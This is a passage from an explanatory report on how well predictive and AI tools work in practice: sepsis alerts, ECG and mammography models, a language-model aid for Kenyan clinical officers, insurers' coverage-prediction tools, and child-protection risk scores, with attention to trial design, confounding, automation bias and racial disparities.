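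Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on those terms, but thought billing codes alone were too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs elsewhere that ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

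Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using it, although more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The table gives approximate numbers per 1,000 visits, with the new version's threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

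| | Sepsis | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version, Michigan | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 | 181 |
| New version, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 165 | 190 |
| New version, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 18 | 11 | 7 | 43 | 54 |

The Michigan rows are not strictly comparable, because the two studies defined sepsis differently. Wong and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients, which is a fairer test. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, and the original had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. When each version caught 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the new version's flags were correct, against 7 to 14 per cent of the original's. The original may have done worse partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to help.

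The new version cannot reliably score patients in their first hour unless a blood count is ready, and the study left out patients who developed sepsis before it could score them reliably. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases in Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases there catches only 42 per cent of all cases. Catching 60 per cent of the remaining cases required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected.

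The study also shows that recorded medical outcomes can depend on doctors' decisions. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The researchers did not test whether the model saves lives.

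### Lower mortality without randomisation

Two other American systems have much more encouraging results on mortality. One is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which alerts doctors to possible sepsis and asks them to confirm it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman et al., 2026) reviews a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS identified before they had received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, after adjustment for recorded differences between the patients.

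Doctors did not choose at random which alerts to confirm, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose 500 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10 per cent risk of death, and another 500 have a confusing mixture of illnesses and a 20 per cent risk. Suppose also that doctors quickly confirm 80 per cent of the obvious cases and 40 per cent of the confusing ones, and that confirming does not affect survival.

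| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed quickly | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Not confirmed quickly | 100 | 300 | 70 | 17.5% |

Quick confirmation appears to cut the death rate by 4.2 points, although it has no effect on it. This is confounding: another factor affects both which patients get a treatment and how those patients do. Statistical adjustment removes it only if the records show how confusing each case was. Confounding could also hide a real benefit, for example if doctors responded fastest to the patients closest to death.

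The other system, Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, was evaluated in a study with a stronger design. Every hour, the system estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die there or need an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours, and it raises an alert when that risk reaches 8 per cent. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied its introduction at 19 Californian hospitals between 2016 and 2019. They compared patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one at hospitals that did not yet have the system. After adjustment, mortality within 30 days was 16 per cent lower in the first group, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 eligible patients.

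The comparison does not depend on how a doctor responded to an alert, so it is more convincing than the TREWS result. But only the first three hospitals started in random order. Managers chose the order of the other 16 for practical reasons, and hospitals that were ready earlier may also have been improving faster in other ways. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the programme began. Escobar and colleagues adjusted for long-term trends, fixed differences between hospitals and how ill each patient was, which reduces these problems but does not remove them.

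Even if the programme did save lives, the model may not account for all of the benefit. Specially trained nurses reviewed each alert remotely and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, a role staffed around the clock by nurses with no other patients. Kaiser Permanente (2020) itself credits this staffing as well as the software. A hospital that bought the model without hiring the nurses would be using an untested system.

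Later studies give further reasons for caution. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Verma and others in which mortality appeared to fall after a hospital introduced a model. When the researchers allowed for changes in a comparison group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out no effect. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* examined the staggered rollout of a ward alert in South Korea and found 22 per cent lower adjusted mortality among patients with sepsis. But patients who triggered alerts did not receive intensive treatment or stronger antibiotics significantly sooner. An alert can save a patient only if somebody acts on it, so the lack of a clear change in treatment suggests that something else may have contributed to the fall in deaths.

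### Randomised trials of alerts and scans

Taj and colleagues found two randomised trials of sepsis alerts in emergency departments. In an American trial with 598 patients, doctors received an alert that did not interrupt them, and a pharmacist received an automatic message. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days rose from 22.5 to 24.1. In a Thai trial, the alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60 to 68 per cent.

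A much larger trial tested sepsis screening by having hospital wards switch to it at different times. Critical Care Reviews, a site that summarises intensive care research, reports that 3.2 per cent of about 29,000 patients died in hospital with screening and 3.1 per cent of about 31,000 without it. After statistical adjustment, screening was associated with 15 per cent lower mortality. Adjustment is reasonable in a trial of this kind, because later patients are more likely to get the screening and this trial overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic. But the benefit does not appear in the raw figures, so the finding depends on the adjustment being right.

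Three trials tested models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Two were built to detect weak pumping by the heart, which doctors can miss on an ECG but confirm with an ultrasound scan. Among 22,641 American primary care patients, one model increased the share newly diagnosed from 1.6 to 2.1 per cent. Among 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan, the other increased it from 1.1 to 1.5 per cent, and a larger share of ultrasound scans found the problem. Mortality after 30 days did not change. Taj and colleagues rate the Taiwanese trial at high risk of bias, partly because the researchers changed its main outcome.

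The third trial, also in Taiwan, is the most impressive. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested a system that warned doctors about patients whose ECG indicated a high risk of death. Among the 15,965 hospital patients in the trial, 3.6 per cent of those in the group with alerts died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The reduction was mainly among patients the model had rated high-risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. This is the only randomised trial in the review by Taj and colleagues that was designed to measure mortality and found a reduction. Nobody has yet shown the same effect in a different health system.

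In breast screening, a model has replaced some of radiologists' work. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's national programme. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women, and a commercial model scored half of the women's mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

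The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors find between screening rounds and screening may have missed. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives final rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to show that the model was not appreciably worse, and it did. AusDoc's headline overstates the result, because the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

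Other results do favour the model. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with the model and 73.8 per cent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. Radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants further studies of later screening rounds and costs. MASAI provides good evidence for replacing the second reader for most women, but little evidence about using the model alone, because at least one human read every mammogram.

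### Language models in live care

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years' training instead of a doctor. Its records system includes AI Consult, which uses a language model to check an officer's notes during the visit and warn of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reported 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool, but no significant difference in what patients said about their recovery.

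A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured whether treatment failed within 14 days. The researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 patients. Experts who reviewed a sample of the notes were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

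The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups of officers worked in different clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the group with the tool and only 24 to the other. The trial also had little chance of detecting a modest benefit, because treatment rarely failed. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool might prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, at a cost of four US cents per patient for the language model, which would be excellent value if the benefit is real. The tool used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the models available by late 2026, so a newer model might do better.

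Hospitals can also use language models to review care after it has been given. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in San Diego in which randomly chosen emergency doctors received feedback from a language model on whether they had followed the official steps for treating sepsis. Compliance was 83 per cent with the feedback and 70 per cent without it. Deaths and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly, although the trial, with 301 patients, could have detected only a very large effect. The biggest improvement was in giving the required amount of fluid. Measured compliance with that step depends heavily on how doctors fill in the record, so some of the gain may come from better record-keeping.

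In a trial of 50 American doctors working on written cases, those using GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored higher than either group. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, in which a person using a model that outperforms them does worse than the model alone. However, written cases leave out examining and questioning the patient.

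### Why better care may not mean better health

Four reviews published between August and October 2026 broadly agree that prediction models improve care processes more consistently than patients' health. In the nine studies that Taj and colleagues reviewed, the models fairly consistently improved care processes, such as how quickly patients received antibiotics. Four of the studies reported lower mortality, but three of those were not randomised. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found two trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither showed a benefit. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) also found more consistent gains in workflow than in patients' health.

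In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) report positive results in 40 of 54 randomised trials. But they judged each trial mainly by its own primary outcome, which might be faster work or more growths found during a colonoscopy, and many of the trials tested chatbots for patients or tools that read images. The 15 predictive and decision-support tools had mixed results, which depended on how well the tool fitted into staff routines.

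The gap exists partly because some of the benefit is lost at each step between an alert and a patient's recovery. Suppose 100 patients on a ward are about to deteriorate. A model flags 60 of them, staff act on 30 of those alerts, 15 patients get treatment earlier than they would have otherwise, and earlier treatment saves three of them. Raising the model's sensitivity from 60 to 80 per cent would save one more patient, while getting staff to act on every alert from the existing model would save three more.

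Evidence from hospitals suggests that a prediction model's effect depends on who receives its alerts and what they do next. In a study of two San Diego emergency departments that Taj and colleagues review, a sepsis model sent its alerts to nurses. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when a nurse responded that they would tell a doctor immediately. In a trial that Jain and colleagues describe, a model that searched health records for signs of dementia did not increase diagnoses when used alone, but combining it with a questionnaire raised the share of patients diagnosed from 12.4 to 15.4 per cent.

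### Wrong advice and lost skill

Doctors will sometimes act on incorrect alerts. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without a model's advice, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians which part of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce the fall in accuracy.

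Experience only partly protects radiologists from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Both experiments took place away from real patients, where mistakes have no consequences and nobody can order another test, so the effects in a clinic could be smaller.

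The Kenyan trial found that ignoring good advice was a more common problem than following bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23 per cent. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. It is unclear how common either problem is elsewhere, because none of the 11 primary care studies that Naye and colleagues reviewed measured how often clinicians relied on the model or overrode it.

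Relying on a model might also weaken doctors' ability to work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced a tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the tool before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

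Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study was observational, and the patients examined without the tool may have differed between the two periods. Doctors may also have been busier. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so the study did not test whether trainees who start with such a tool ever acquire the skill. How much any loss matters to a hospital depends on how often the tool is unavailable or wrong.

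### When the insurer owns the model

A hospital has a reason to fix a model that raises too many false alarms, because they waste its staff's time. An insurer whose model predicts too short a recovery may save money unless patients challenge the result. This conflict of interest is central to a lawsuit over nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need a nursing home or similar care after leaving hospital. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. UnitedHealth is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the American government's insurance for older people.

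The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used a prediction tool, nH Predict, to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and that the tool has an error rate of 90 per cent. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and the complaint states that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. If 1,000 patients lose their cover, two appeal and both win, the appeals do not show whether the other 998 denials were right. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90 per cent is a poor estimate of the overall error rate. But because so few patients appeal, an insurer could make many wrong denials at little cost.

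UnitedHealth says that it uses nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to decide coverage, and that its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. A US Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The rise is consistent with the families' account, but the company also changed other parts of its review process. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue breach of contract because UnitedHealth's documents had promised that clinical staff would make these decisions, but he did not settle what role the model had played.

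The government's own Medicare programme has traditionally required little advance approval for treatment. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year test called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Each company receives a share of the Medicare spending it prevents.

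Critics object that paying companies a share of the savings rewards refusals. Suppose a company receives 10 per cent of savings and reviews requests for a $10,000 procedure. Refusing 20 unnecessary requests earns it $20,000. Wrongly refusing 10 others earns it another $10,000, unless appeals or penalties take the money back. Officials respond that they chose treatments with a history of fraud or overuse and excluded emergency care. They also adjust payments for the quality of the companies' work, require a licensed clinician to make every refusal and let doctors resubmit a request as often as they like. How well these safeguards work depends on how many wrong refusals go unchallenged, which cannot be determined from savings figures.

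Several states legally require clinicians to be involved when insurers deny care as medically unnecessary. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a physician or another qualified professional to make these denials and requires AI tools to take account of the patient's own circumstances. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make them. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial personally. Insurers generally respond that automation mainly speeds up approvals and that clinicians already make the denials.

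These laws have limited reach because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage decisions and the plans that many large employers fund themselves. Medicare guidance from February 2024 lets private plans use an algorithm to assist a decision, as long as they base the decision on the individual patient. A required signature may also involve very little judgement. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system was a simple tool that sorted routine claims without AI and helped it pay doctors faster.

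## Risk scores in child protection

Child protection agencies mostly deal with families who have been reported by someone else and have not asked for help. An agency can do harm by leaving a child with a dangerous parent or by investigating a family that has done nothing wrong. Three randomised trials have tested whether a risk score helps agencies decide which families to investigate. One of them used hospital records to measure injuries, an outcome that the agency does not itself decide.

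### A few minutes for each report

American agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year, concerning roughly a tenth of the country's children. Many come from teachers, doctors and police officers, whom the law requires to report suspicions. Workers have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and agencies don't have the staff to visit every family. About half of reports lead to an investigation. Families who aren't investigated often never learn that anyone reported them.

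In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, the law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it. Staff decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege neglect and made up 79 per cent of reports in 2017. Before 2016 they could look up a family's history in the county's linked records, but they had little guidance on how to use it. They also did not learn what later happened to the families, so, like bail judges, they had little chance to improve. Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, defends the use of a model on these grounds. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System’s Struggle* reports her view that workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with very imperfect information.

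### How the score works

Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool uses records of births, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), mental health and drug treatment, jail and probation. From these it estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years, and shows the worker a score from 1 to 20. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, as its Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

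For the highest scores, the tool recommends an investigation by default, and a supervisor has to override that recommendation to prevent one. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) calls this the high-risk protocol.

Later tools in Colorado use the same scale but make no recommendation. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes one that developers fitted to about 500,000 past records of reported children. It uses several hundred facts, mainly about the household's earlier contact with child protection, and leaves out race, ethnicity and disability. Its AUC is 0.76, slightly higher than that of most bail tools. A score of 15 corresponds to a 14 per cent chance of removal and a score of 20 to 48 per cent, so about half of the children with the top score will stay at home.

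The score does not reflect the new allegation. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse can get a low score, although state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history can get a high score even when the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. Workers therefore always have relevant information that the model lacks, so decision support is more promising here than in settings where the person and the model use the same facts.

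### The trial that measured injuries

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about six workers met on weekday mornings, listened to each report and agreed on whether to investigate. Households were randomly assigned to have their scores shown to the team or hidden, and a family that was reported again kept its original assignment. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

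For hospital outcomes, the researchers analysed the 3,431 children reported in the first year, to allow time for injuries to appear. They had not planned this restriction, but the results were similar for the full sample. Without the score, there were 21 hospital visits for injuries per 100 children. With it, there were about 15, a fall of 29 per cent. The plausible range is wide, from about 1 to 11 fewer visits per 100 children. The share of children with the worst hospital records also fell, from 1.6 to 0.5 per cent.

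Hospital visits for cancer and Covid-19, which have little to do with maltreatment, did not change, and the total number of visits did not change significantly. This makes it less likely that the figures reflect parents avoiding hospitals for fear of another report.

Teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports whether or not they saw the score, and seeing it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. It seems to have changed which children they chose among those with the same score. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, and on 6 per cent when it had not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm later if the team had seen the score, although this result was only marginally significant.

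Notes from the meetings suggest how this happened. Teams with the score were more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to distinguish new events from old ones. Most of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty recorded in the notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. They cannot rule out that seeing any number would have reminded teams to consider the family's past. The changes in wording were also small, about four percentage points each, so this explanation is more tentative than the result on injuries.

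State law ruled out directly testing whether following the score alone would have worked better, so the researchers estimated a best case for it. They assumed that the agency investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, and that not investigating the others caused them no extra harm. Teams with the score appeared to do slightly better than this best case, but the difference could be due to chance. Investigating every child with a score of 20, a stricter rule than Allegheny's default, would have raised the number of investigations by a fifth for little apparent benefit.

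### Two other trials

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a score at a different point in the process, when supervisors in Northampton County decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The trial covered 4,752 referrals. With the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment were fewer. Little changed for children at lower risk, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

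The first of the three trials began in Douglas County, Colorado, in February 2019. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated it and found modest effects.

| Trial | Length | Decision | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | 1 year | Whether to investigate | Modest effects |
| Grimon and Mills | 17 months | Whether to investigate | 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, same number of investigations |
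| Baron and colleagues | 14 months | Which cases need closer scrutiny | More foster care and services at the highest risk, fewer later reports |

The Douglas County trial may have understated any lasting effect because it randomly assigned the score to teams on particular days, so a family that came up for a decision twice could have one made with the score and one without. In Grimon and Mills's trial, 42 per cent of children came up again. If the same happened among 1,000 Douglas County children in the group without the score, 420 would come up again and about 210 of them would go to a team that had the score, which would shrink any later difference between the groups.

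### What caseworkers said in their meetings

The Douglas County researchers also analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). The meetings covered 207 reports, some with the score and some without. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score disagreed with their own view, they usually explained it away by saying that the model gave too much weight to old events or did not account for the context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, and no opposition to the tool in principle.

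Part of this fits the injury trial well. Teams in that trial also did not investigate high-scoring children more often. A worker read out the scores before the team deliberated, so there was often no earlier decision to reverse, and the score could have affected what the team discussed without anyone announcing a change of mind.

The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the transcripts. If half of the 207 reports came with a score, two changed decisions are about 20 per 1,000 scored reports. The injury trial's best estimate is 60 fewer hospital visits per 1,000 children, so each changed decision would have to prevent three visits. That is hard to believe when children without the score averaged 0.21 visits each. At the bottom of the plausible range, 13 fewer visits per 1,000, each changed decision would have to prevent about two thirds of a visit, which is conceivable for children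 in serious danger. Either the score changed many more decisions than the transcripts show, or the two counties used it differently, or the true effect is well below the estimated 29 per cent reduction.

A larger but weaker study also found small effects. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a western county whose software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 observations, access to the score led to fewer investigations of low-risk children and more use of a less intrusive assessment. It had no such effect for higher-risk children, and the effects faded over time, as did the effects of court tools in Texas and Virginia.

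### Which outcomes count as success

One of the main results in Northampton County was fewer later reports, which could mean that children were safer. It could also mean that more children were removed, because a child in foster care no longer lives with parents whom a neighbour or teacher might report. Suppose an agency removes 10 of 100 high-risk children, and 30 per cent of the other 90 are reported again, making 27 reports. If the agency removes 20 instead, the same rate among the remaining 80 gives 24 reports, although no home has become safer.

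The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because families who receive services see more professionals, who may notice and report more problems. A fall in reports despite the extra services would then be more impressive. Allegheny stopped using repeat reports as a prediction target because it considered them a poor sign of serious maltreatment. If that is right, researchers also shouldn't rely on them to judge the model.

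A rise in removals is a success if the agency found children in danger whom it would otherwise have missed, but a failure if supervisors frightened by a high risk score separated families who could have managed with help. Telling which happened requires following the removed children and comparing them with similar children who stayed at home.

Hospital injury records are a better measure because doctors record injuries regardless of what the agency decides. They still leave out most neglect and emotional harm, as well as the distress that an investigation causes.

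### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

More than half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although Black people are 13.5 per cent of the population. Before the county introduced the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. When scores were later calculated for those earlier reports, the gap among reports with the same score was 6 points.

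Rittenhouse and colleagues compared reports from before and after August 2016. The gap between Black and white families narrowed by about 3 percentage points for investigations and by 1.7 points, or nearly half, for removals within three months. For removals, they also used a comparison group of abuse reports, which by law must be investigated whatever the score, and got a similar result. Some other change that affected Black and white families differently could still explain part of the effect.

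The gap narrowed mostly among high-scoring reports, where the default favours an investigation. That default may close the gap by bringing more white families under investigation. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams with the score instead investigated fewer low-scoring Black children. Teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate these children than other low-scoring children, while teams with it investigated both groups at similar rates. Critics of surveillance would prefer to narrow the gap this way, but the evidence is limited because the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in the comparison may have had as few as 23.

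Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that staff opened fewer needless investigations and missed fewer cases among both Black and white children. They count an investigation as needless if the agency did not go on to remove the child, and a case as missed if the agency did not investigate but later removed the child, so both measures depend on the agency's own decisions. The county's earlier *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) was less favourable and found that accuracy may have fallen slightly on one measure.

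For a time, a software fault made the Allegheny system display some wrong scores, which allowed researchers to test whether workers follow the tool blindly. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), whose study Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise, found that workers' decisions had generally moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but that workers were less likely to follow the wrong ones. They could still read the allegation and the family's records, which presumably revealed some of the errors. Their caution reduced the effect of the fault, but it would be a poor substitute for checking the software.

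### Objections to scoring families

Critics object that the tools subject poor families to closer scrutiny because poor families have more public records. A parent who sees a private therapist and pays for private drug treatment may not appear in the county's data, while a parent who gets the same help through Medicaid does. Two equally safe homes can therefore get different scores.

Supporters answer that workers already looked up these records, and that poverty itself is linked to maltreatment. In the Colorado trial, harm fell more among children whose families received food assistance than among other children. But Grimon and Mills estimate from the same trial that following the score without human oversight would have created disparities in investigations of low-income and Hispanic children, which the workers avoided. Haim and Vaithianathan cite Parker and others (2022), who found that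 after counties in one state adopted such tools, investigations of poorer families rose in some counties, while disparities fell in others. If poverty raises the risk of maltreatment, money or childcare might also help a family more than an investigation would.

Disabled parents have a similar complaint. A tool that uses mental health records may raise a parent's score because of a condition the parent manages well, and parents who know this might avoid treatment. Developers can leave disability out of a tool, as they did in Colorado, but other facts, such as receipt of certain benefits, may still be associated with it.

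Parents in Allegheny County cannot challenge their risk scores because, the Associated Press reported, neither they nor their lawyers are allowed to know them. They therefore can never be sure what part the tool played. The county can reply that the score only helps to decide whether someone visits. An investigator still has to assess the home, and a court has to order any removal. Parents also could not inspect a worker's hunch before the county introduced the tool in 2016. This reply addresses concerns about removal better than concerns about investigation, which can frighten families even when it finds nothing. Because the scores are secret, parents also cannot correct a false record that raises their score every time somebody reports them.

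The most basic objection is that removal can harm children by separating them from parents, siblings and school. A tool that predicts removal does not estimate whether removal would help. Grimon and Mills found that injuries fell but removals did not, which suggests that better choices about whom to visit can protect children without more separations. The objection applies more strongly to the Northampton County trial, where placements rose.

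### Who built and tested the tools

A small group of researchers has been involved in much of this work. Rhema Vaithianathan's team at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand led the development of the Allegheny and Colorado tools, working closely with the American researcher Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Charitable foundations helped pay for the Allegheny tool and its evaluation. The county's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) names the Richard King Mellon Foundation and Casey Family Programs among the funders, and Stanford University as the evaluator of the tool's impact.

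Both developers co-wrote the favourable study of racial disparities in Allegheny. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool they tested, and Princeton University funded their project, but their trial was part of a wider research programme that the two developers lead. These ties are a reason for outsiders to replicate the research. They do not seem to guarantee favourable findings, since Vaithianathan also co-wrote the study that found small and fading effects. The developers also did not have access to the hospital records in the injury trial when they built the model. None of the researchers who analysed the Douglas County transcripts helped develop that county's tool.

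Political support has varied. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022 amid concern about racial bias. The federal government has since introduced grants for agencies to design and test predictive models, according to Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026).

### The debate in Britain

English councils turned to predictive models after budget cuts and a series of inquiries into child deaths, as the University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children’s social care* recounts. At least five had developed software for child safeguarding, according to the British Association of Social Workers. Councils stopped many of their pilots before using them on live cases.

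In 2020 a government-created research centre reported on an early test of models built for English children's services. The best model missed four in five of the children at risk, according to *Bad decisions*, a campaign page by Rights for Children. That figure depends on the threshold for flagging a child, so it does not by itself show that the models ranked children worse than the American ones.

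In Britain, Burke, Knowles and Ashworth reviewed 37 studies in *Beware the algorithm* (2026) and warned that models trained on data from unequal systems may reproduce or deepen the inequality. In July 2026 the family law barrister Baljinder Bath called for a pause before councils go further. *Predictive AI in children's social care* (4PB, 2026), a summary from her chambers, accepts that the tools could do good but warns that they could harm marginalised groups.

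On 20 November 2026 the government published its first guidance on AI across children's and adults' social care in England. It is not legally binding. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), promotes AI mainly for transcribing meetings, summarising notes and searching long case histories. In it, the chief social worker for children stresses that professional judgement should stay central. Searching case histories is close to what Grimon and Mills think the Colorado score did for its users. If they are right, a good summary without a score might bring some of the same benefit and avoid some of the objections, but none of the three trials tested one.

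## Automated decisions on welfare benefits and fraud

Benefit agencies use scores to help decide whose claims to check for fraud or mistakes, much as child protection staff use them to help decide which families to visit. Benefit agencies also use software that applies a fixed rule to people's records and issues debts or penalties. Levy and colleagues note that people call both "algorithms". As a result, critics of predictive models sometimes cite scandals that involved fixed rules rather than predictions.

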